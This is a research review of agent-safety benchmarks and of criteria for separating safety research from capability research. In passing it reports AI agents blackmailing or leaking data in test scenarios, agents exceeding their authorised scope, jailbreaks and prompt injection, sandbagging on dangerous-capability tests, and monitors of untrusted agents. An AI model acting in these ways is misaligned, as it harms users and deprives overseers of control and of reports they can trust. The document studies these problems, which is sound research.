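Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and each benchmark ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm but last on R-Judge specificity, correctly judging only 4% of the safe records to be safe. GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues expected some disagreement because the benchmarks test different behaviour, and they do not take it as proof that any benchmark is faulty. But a developer could choose a different model depending on which benchmark they looked at. Wang and colleagues cite a smaller comparison from the same year by Miles Li and colleagues, who also found little agreement between four agent-safety benchmarks across 12 models.

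With 18 models in the audit, clearing more safe records on R-Judge had almost no correlation (2%) with performance on AgentHarm. Among the first seven models, the correlation was −64%, which seemed to show a trade-off. A possible explanation for that early result was that training a model to refuse harmful tasks makes it suspicious of harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the groups, the correlation was at least 50%, positive or negative, which is about how often two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate that strongly. The correlation across all 18 models was also unstable, ranging from −22% to 39% when they left out one developer's models at a time.

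The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also shrank as models were added, from 85% among the first nine to 16% among 20. Someone who tested only the first nine would have classed specificity as a capability measure.

### Predicting behaviour outside the benchmarks

To check whether the benchmark predicts what a model does elsewhere, Wang and colleagues compared its scores with three other tests. One measured success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Another put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded how often they avoided doing so. The third measured resistance to three published jailbreaks.

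To separate safety from knowledge, they ranked the models on each test, subtracted the part of each ranking that knowledge predicted, and correlated what was left. The table gives the ordinary correlation for knowledge and these adjusted correlations for the benchmarks, using 19 to 21 models.

| Predictor | Success on retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
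| Knowledge (MMLU and GPQA) | 60% | −44% | 8% |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −9% | 37% | −11% |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | 16% | 28% | 21% |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −23% | 13% | 72% |

Knowledge correlated with success on ordinary tasks, but not with both kinds of safe behaviour. None of the safety scores clearly improved predictions of task success beyond what knowledge alone predicted. This is weak evidence that the safety scores are unrelated to task success, because a study of this size would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

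The strongest adjusted result is the link between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the link shows that their results agree on this one kind of safety. When Wang and colleagues resample by developer, the link's 95% interval runs from 17% to 97%. The interval would include zero if the two models without usable AgentHarm results had both scored well on that test.

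Wang and colleagues later expanded the set to 41 models from 12 developers. When they added R-Judge results for five of the new models, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks fell from 37% to 23%. This was below the 30% minimum they had set for continuing, so they gave the remaining new models only the knowledge, blackmail and jailbreak tests. They did not run InjecAgent or AgentHarm on any of the new models. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −44% to −16% (interval −54% to 22%), and the correlation for jailbreaks rose from 8% to 34% (interval 3% to 60%). They could not rule out that either of these two changes was due to chance.

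The larger set also showed wide differences between developers. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, while DeepSeek-V3, with a similar knowledge score, scored 0.19. Safety scores tended to rise with knowledge scores among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but to fall among Mistral's and Qwen's. The comparison included only four to eight models from each developer. Safety training could explain the pattern, but so could abilities that MMLU and GPQA do not test.

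The audit is exploratory throughout. The researchers wrote down predictions before each stage, but they had seen earlier results by then, and nobody independently recorded when the predictions were made. They also ran each model only once per benchmark. Resampling the questions suggested the rankings on most tests were stable, but it cannot show how much a model's behaviour would change on a second run. The Princeton results give some reason to worry about this, since agents often got different outcomes when repeating the same task.

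### Where the two studies meet

Both studies show that metrics grouped under the same property can differ widely in how closely they track capability. Calibration and discrimination both count as predictability, but one rose with accuracy much more closely than the other. The difference is even larger between R-Judge's F1 and specificity, which both count as safety.

Compliance follows accuracy closely on the Princeton tracker, while AgentHarm scores hardly follow knowledge at all, but these results need not conflict because they measure different failures. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, a mistake that a more able agent is less likely to make. The same mistake can also cause the agent to fail the task, which lowers its accuracy as well as its compliance. An agent that completes a harmful request on AgentHarm has made no such mistake, and greater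 ability may help it finish. Shah and colleagues' argument that capability will fix most mistakes fits the Princeton results on compliance, but the audit gives no reason to extend it to misuse.

Neither study tested its scores against losses in real use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that, before release, their metrics could have exposed the weaknesses behind the Replit deletion and the unauthorised Operator purchase. But they matched the incidents to metrics afterwards and did not run the tests on those products.

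Like the 2024 correlations, neither study can show what a particular technique does, because finished models differ in many ways at once. If a new model is better calibrated than an old one, a calibration method may have worked, or the model may just have become more accurate. When Yin and colleagues trained a single model to reason about tool use, its task reward doubled and it became far more likely to make up tools. This effect could easily have been absent from a ranking of commercial models, because developers may have added other training that hid it.

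The scaffold is a further complication, because Rabanser and colleagues used only one for each benchmark. Albayaydh and colleagues find that more scaffolding does not reliably make agents more dependable. They describe a test of ten leading agents in which sampling several attempts at a task did not consistently help, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. An agent that was better at telling might benefit from the same scaffold, so whether a technique works may depend on the model.

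## Criteria for telling safety work from capability work

Researchers have proposed at least six criteria for deciding whether a project counts as safety work: whether it raises general capability, whether the scores it improves usually rise with capability, how it affects a single model, what causes the harm it prevents, whether better models would still have the problem it addresses, and whether companies would fix that problem anyway. These criteria often give conflicting answers for agent reliability.

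### Whether the work raises general capability

A capability externality is the gain in general capability that a piece of safety research causes as a side effect. General capability means skills that are useful almost everywhere, such as reasoning, planning and carrying out clear instructions. Hendrycks estimates this side effect for a range of research areas in one of the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts. A researcher can test a new technique for it by comparing a model's scores on broad benchmarks with and without the technique.

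Whether research improves general capability depends on how researchers approach a topic as well as on the topic itself. Training image recognisers to resist deliberately misleading pictures makes them much less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it does not improve general capability. But training language models on misleading examples written by people does seem to improve it. Hendrycks recommends research on honesty (whether a model says what it believes) over research on truthfulness, which also rewards a model for knowing more. He warns against training models on people's preferences between answers, because people prefer smarter models.

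*Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an online AI safety textbook, explains why capability gains from safety work matter even when they prevent some harm. A more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers, but it may also be better at deceiving people. The textbook recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up the development of safety features and slowing the development of more dangerous ones.

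People who accept this aim disagree about how to pursue it. Hendrycks wants research areas to keep their capability externalities minimal as they grow. Others would accept some gain in capability for a large enough gain in safety. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, while another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. Someone who minimises capability gains will choose the first project, while someone who weighs the two effects will choose the second unless a unit of capability does more harm than 9 units of safety prevent.

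Maximising the ratio of safety to capability can favour either project, depending on whether the ratio is measured for each project or for the whole field. The first project has the better ratio on its own because it adds no capability. But if all past research adds up to 100 units of safety and 100 of capability, the first project would raise the field's ratio to 1.01, and the second would raise it to about 1.09.

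Supporters of the minimising rule accept that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but they doubt that researchers can judge it well when competition and wishful thinking push them towards the answer their laboratory wants. They cite safety research on training models from human feedback, which they say brought ChatGPT forward and drew billions of dollars into AI. Critics reply that the rule would sacrifice realistic approaches to safety for small delays in AI development. One critic's rough guess is that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects entirely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

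A more serious problem for agent reliability is that the test ignores commercial value. An airline agent that gives the same answer every time may be much easier to sell without reasoning any better than before. Supporters of the test concede that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, but consider this effect small compared with that of direct work on capability. It may not be small for agents, since companies now limit unreliable agents to short tasks. The test can also be too strict. It counts carrying out clear instructions as a general capability, so a method that stops an agent from deleting the wrong file may fail simply because the agent now does what its user asked.

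### Comparing many models, or changing one

Ren and colleagues' correlation across many models is a good way to check a company's claim that its new model is safer than its old one, but a poor way to judge a single technique.

Comparing finished models can hide the harm done by a single training method. Hendrycks mentions mixup, which trains image models on blends of two pictures. Developers use it to make models more accurate, but it makes them worse at detecting unfamiliar images and can harm their calibration. A ranking of finished models could still show accuracy and detection rising together if other changes in the better models outweighed the damage from mixup.

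Testing a technique on a fixed model avoids this problem. The researcher runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the technique, and measures harm and the rate of task success. If harm falls and success does not rise, the technique has improved safety without making the agent more capable. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5, abstaining when two answers disagree, passes this test because it reduced errors far more than it reduced accuracy.

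When a technique reduces harm and raises task success, a researcher can compare the result with the trend across models. Suppose wrong refunds usually fall by 1 percentage point for each 10-point rise in task success. A new technique raises an agent's success from 70% to 80% and cuts its wrong refunds from 4% to 1%. Capability would account for 1 point of the fall, and the other 2 points would be differential safety progress. This split is only as reliable as the trend, which may be based on a few models.

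Safety researchers already use fixed models in some areas. According to Hendrycks, for example, many calibration methods leave a model's accuracy unchanged. Agent researchers could do the same, but they would need to record how severe each failure is as well as whether the task succeeded. Otherwise, an agent that went from sending ten late replies to deleting one database would appear to have improved.

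A good result on a fixed model does not show what people will do with the safer agent. An undo function may pass the test perfectly, but an airline may then dismiss its reviewer because the agent has that function. The result may also not hold for the next model, which may make different mistakes or already include the technique in its training.

### What causes the harm

Another test sorts work by the four risk areas in Google DeepMind's safety plan: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Under this test, work against misuse and misalignment is a priority for safety research, while work against mistakes belongs mostly to ordinary engineering.

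Shah and colleagues limit their plan to harm severe enough to damage humanity. They exclude events such as a self-driving car crash, because human drivers already have fatal crashes regularly. For most lesser risks, they recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and tightening the safeguards in response. They reason that standard engineering practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI mistakes.

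They name four remedies for mistakes:

- making AI more capable
- keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes
- using shields that check whether an action is safe
- deploying it in stages

Only the first makes the model more capable. Agent developers could pursue the other three with the models they have today, so the plan does not imply that all work on mistakes is capability work.

The test is hardest to apply when it depends on what an agent knew. If an airline's AI agent refunds the wrong person because it misread the booking, it made a mistake, but if it knew the customer was not entitled to the money, it was misaligned. Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of knowing, which includes cases where a model has learned an instinctive bias or where training has taught it to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. Under a broad enough notion, even the unverified $500 transfers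 in Liu and colleagues' tests could count as misalignment, because the agents had noticed that the verification tool was missing.

Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas overlap and do not cover every risk. Their plan against misalignment includes restricting what an AI can access and training it to check with the user before important, irreversible actions, and these measures also prevent accidents. A researcher who built a better permission system could therefore call it safety work under this test, even if honest mistakes triggered it far more often than misaligned behaviour did.

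### Whether better models would still have the problem

A researcher can look for the problems that Ren and colleagues expect to outlast capability gains by extending the trend between capability and a safety score to perfect capability and seeing how much of the problem would remain. Hendrycks reports that even 100% accuracy at ordinary image recognition would be far from solving the problem of detecting unfamiliar images.

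Some problems may get worse as AI becomes more capable. Hendrycks expects AI to have a stronger incentive to seek power, because doing so becomes a more workable way to achieve its goals. He sees little evidence that honesty improves with capability, and notes that dishonesty may become more useful to a model that is good at it. Adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, barely improves. He expects some advances to improve calibration and others to worsen it.

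Such predictions can go wrong when developers change how they train models. Someone who looked only at model size in the tests by Sinha and colleagues would have expected self-conditioning to persist and missed the effect of training models to write out their reasoning.

A problem can also do a lot of harm before better models solve it. Suppose agents make mistakes that cost their users $10 million a year, and the next generation of models will eliminate those mistakes in three years. A fix that works now would save users up to $30 million. Leaving the problem to future models makes sense only when the wait is short, or when a researcher could prevent more harm by working on something else.

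More capable models may not solve problems that depend on one model's strength relative to another's. A future monitor may be far better than today's at catching agents that exceed their authority, but it will also face more capable agents, so its success depends on whether monitors improve faster than the agents they watch.

### Whether companies would fix it anyway

A funder applying the incentive test asks who is harmed when the agent fails, whether customers can notice the failure before buying, and whether the fix makes the agent more or less useful. A company usually has a strong incentive to stop its agent from abandoning tasks halfway. It has less incentive to prevent rare harm to people who aren't its customers, especially if the safeguard also makes the agent slower.

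O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) note in *Expert Survey* that a developer may have little incentive to find out whether its model is deliberately performing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, because a low score makes it easier to meet regulatory standards. Research on detecting this behaviour would therefore do well on the incentive test. In contrast, Hendrycks notes that research on what happens inside models attracts plenty of funding, partly because companies find opaque models hard to use in areas such as medicine. This research could still expose deception, so a topic can be both commercially attractive and important for safety.

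An incentive doesn't guarantee that a company will find a fix soon. If outside researchers find one six months before the company would have, users avoid six months of losses. The funder should count those avoided losses as the project's benefit, rather than all the harm the fix will ever prevent. The incentive test is therefore more useful for deciding how much to spend on the research than for classifying it as safety or capability work.

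Companies may also fix only the part of a problem that customers notice, because the incentive to make an agent reliable in demonstrations differs from the incentive to make it reliable for everyone its actions affect. For example, benchmarks that reward guessing give developers a reason to discourage caution, even if users would be better off with it.

### Objections to using two labels

Some people think that sorting research into "safety" and "capability" is a mistake. They would instead assess how a project affects each risk and each benefit separately. Scalable oversight, for example, gives AI systems more accurate feedback, which makes them less likely to learn the wrong goals. It also makes the systems more commercially useful, which may speed up their development and worsen misuse or competition between countries. On this view, calling a project "safety research" is little more than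 a way to praise it for doing more good than most research.

Applying this approach to agents would mean recording that lower error rates reduce accidents, help criminals whose requests get past a model's refusals, and encourage companies to use agents more widely. This describes the effects better than a single label does. But a funder must still decide whether fewer accidents today are worth a somewhat higher risk of misuse, and nobody has a reliable way to compare the two.

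The capability-enabled safety hypothesis also challenges the distinction. It holds that progress in capability drives progress in safety, because only once models are capable enough can researchers study some dangerous behaviours or use some safety techniques. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that separating the two is a false dichotomy, and that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also said that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress, which still requires some way to tell them apart.

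An analysis of 477 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 gives limited support to the hypothesis. Only 2.7% needed the most capable models of their time to establish their main result. Stronger models helped another 33% but weren't essential, and the remaining 64% used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed the most capable models. A language model made these judgements. When the analyst scored ten papers by hand on the same four-point scale, five scores matched the model's and five differed by one point. The sample leaves out unpublished research inside AI companies, where access to the newest models probably matters most.

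Even if the hypothesis is right, it describes what safety researchers need and doesn't determine whether a particular project is safety work. Researchers need strong agents to test whether such agents still fail inconsistently, but they can use the ones companies have already built. Critics add that the risk of deliberate harm depends on how safe AI is by the time it can cause that harm, so reaching that point sooner doesn't help. They accept that more capable AI makes fewer accidental errors.

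### How research agendas treat reliability

The *Singapore Consensus* defines safety research broadly enough to include most reliability work, but it doesn't settle which projects should get funding first. O'Brien and colleagues tried to answer that question by surveying experts on 105 areas of AI reliability and security research.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose areas they knew and rated how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score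 out of 25. They ranked 76 areas and left out 29 that had too few ratings.

The table shows the top-ranked area and five that bear on agent reliability.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
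| Evaluating the safety of agents' tools | 20 | 4.11 | 3.89 | 15.99 |
| Coping with vague or shifting goals | 26 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 15.28 |
| Measuring uncertainty | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |

Nine experts rated the oversight of agents, and agreed more closely than experts did on most areas. Only four rated the measurement of uncertainty. If one of those four had given it one more point for importance, uncertainty measurement would have risen from 35th to joint 28th. The lower ranks are therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional and cannot rule out that experts favoured their own fields.

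The survey also set a very high threshold for harm, at $10 billion of damage. Agents would have to delete company databases or send refunds to strangers on an enormous scale to reach it. An expert could therefore value work on such failures and still give it a low rating. None of the 105 areas is specifically about making agents behave the same way on repeated runs or giving them an undo function, so the survey does not rank either.

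The area with the highest score, predicting new abilities as models grow, would do poorly on the capability externality test. One respondent worried that this research would also produce dual-use advances (useful for both good and harmful purposes) that could cancel out the safety benefits, and suggested helping independent researchers and academic laboratories work with the newest models. Hendrycks also warns that studying how general capabilities grow with scale may have capability externalities. Respondents who rated the oversight of agents worried instead that governments could use monitoring tools for surveillance.

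O'Brien and colleagues treat wider use as a benefit, arguing that public money for these areas could bring "increased reliability leading to broader adoption". Critics of reliability research could cite the same prediction as a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

### The tests applied to five projects

The table applies the six tests to five projects on agent reliability. A verdict of "safety" or "capability" shows which kind of work the test suggests the project is. E marks a verdict based mainly on evidence, and J marks one based mainly on judgement.

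| Test | Fewer errors per step | Calibrated abstention | Consistency across runs | Undo and narrow permissions | Staying within authorised scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability externality | Capability (E) | Safety (E) | Safety (J) | Safety (J) | Safety (J) |
| Correlation across models | Capability (E) | Mixed (E) | Mixed (E) | Does not apply | Mixed (E) |
| Fixed model | Mixed (E) | Safety (E) | Mixed (J) | Safety (J) | Safety (J) |
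| Source of harm | Capability (J) | Mixed (J) | Capability (J) | Safety (J) | Safety (J) |
| Persistence | Capability (E) | Safety (E) | Safety (E) | Safety (J) | Safety (E) |
| Incentive | Capability (E) | Mixed (J) | Capability (J) | Capability (E) | Mixed (E) |

Fifteen of the 29 verdicts rest on evidence, but much of it is indirect. For example, the evidence on calibrated abstention comes largely from image recognisers and factual questions, not from agents that can spend money. All the verdicts on the source of harm rest on judgement, because they depend on how broadly one interprets what an agent knows.

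Lowering errors per step is the clearest case of capability work. Stronger models already make fewer errors at every stage of a task, and training on long tasks directly raises their success rate. The result is mixed when the model is held fixed, because errors fall and success rises together. The work may still prevent harm, but ordinary progress in AI is likely to produce much of the same improvement, and companies already pay for it.

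Calibrated abstention has a better claim to be safety work. Calibration improves with accuracy in some tests and hardly at all in others, and agents' ability to tell which tasks they will fail has improved less reliably than their success rate, so the persistence criterion favours safety. The source-of-harm criterion gives a mixed result. A wrong guess is a mistake, but Shah and colleagues also want uncertainty estimates to help decide when a monitor should pass a suspicious case to a more capable one. Companies have conflicting incentives because customers want fewer invented answers while benchmarks often reward guessing.

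Undo functions and narrow permissions do well on every test that applies except incentives. They limit the damage from errors without making the model more capable. Better models will still sometimes make irreversible mistakes, and narrow permissions can also contain a misaligned agent. However, companies already restrict what most of their agents can do, so a funder would need to look for gaps, such as protection for people who are not the company's customers. The evidence on incentives is mostly about limits on agents, not investment in undo functions.

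The tests mostly support treating scope as a safety problem, although the correlation results depend on what researchers count as a violation. Compliance rose with accuracy on the Princeton tasks, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems despite being capable. The incentive test gives a mixed result because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over this problem, but only after an incident in which another company suffered part of the damage.

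The criteria conflict most over consistency across runs. Consistency seems less closely linked to accuracy than calibration or compliance is, though the link is uncertain, and it has improved slowly so far, which suggests that better models will not quickly solve the problem. Both points favour classing it as safety work. But customers have good reason to pay for an agent that gives the same answer every time, so the incentive test points towards capability work.

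The fixed-model test shows why consistency is hard to classify. Suppose an airline's agent approves or denies refund requests. It is right 60% of the time on half the requests and 40% of the time on the other half, so its average accuracy is 50%. If the airline runs the agent five independent times on each request and uses the majority decision, the agent will be right about 68% of the time on the first half and 32% on the second. Its outcome consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.13, but its average accuracy is still 50%, so the airline sends out just as many wrong decisions as before.

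Harm falls if the airline finds out which requests the agent usually gets wrong and gives them to a person, but it may rise if the airline stops checking the agent's answers because they have become more consistent. A funder who wants consistency research to improve safety could therefore support methods that identify the tasks an agent will repeatedly fail, and publish the results so that buyers can restrict the agent. Agent companies have less reason to publish those results than to advertise a higher consistency score.
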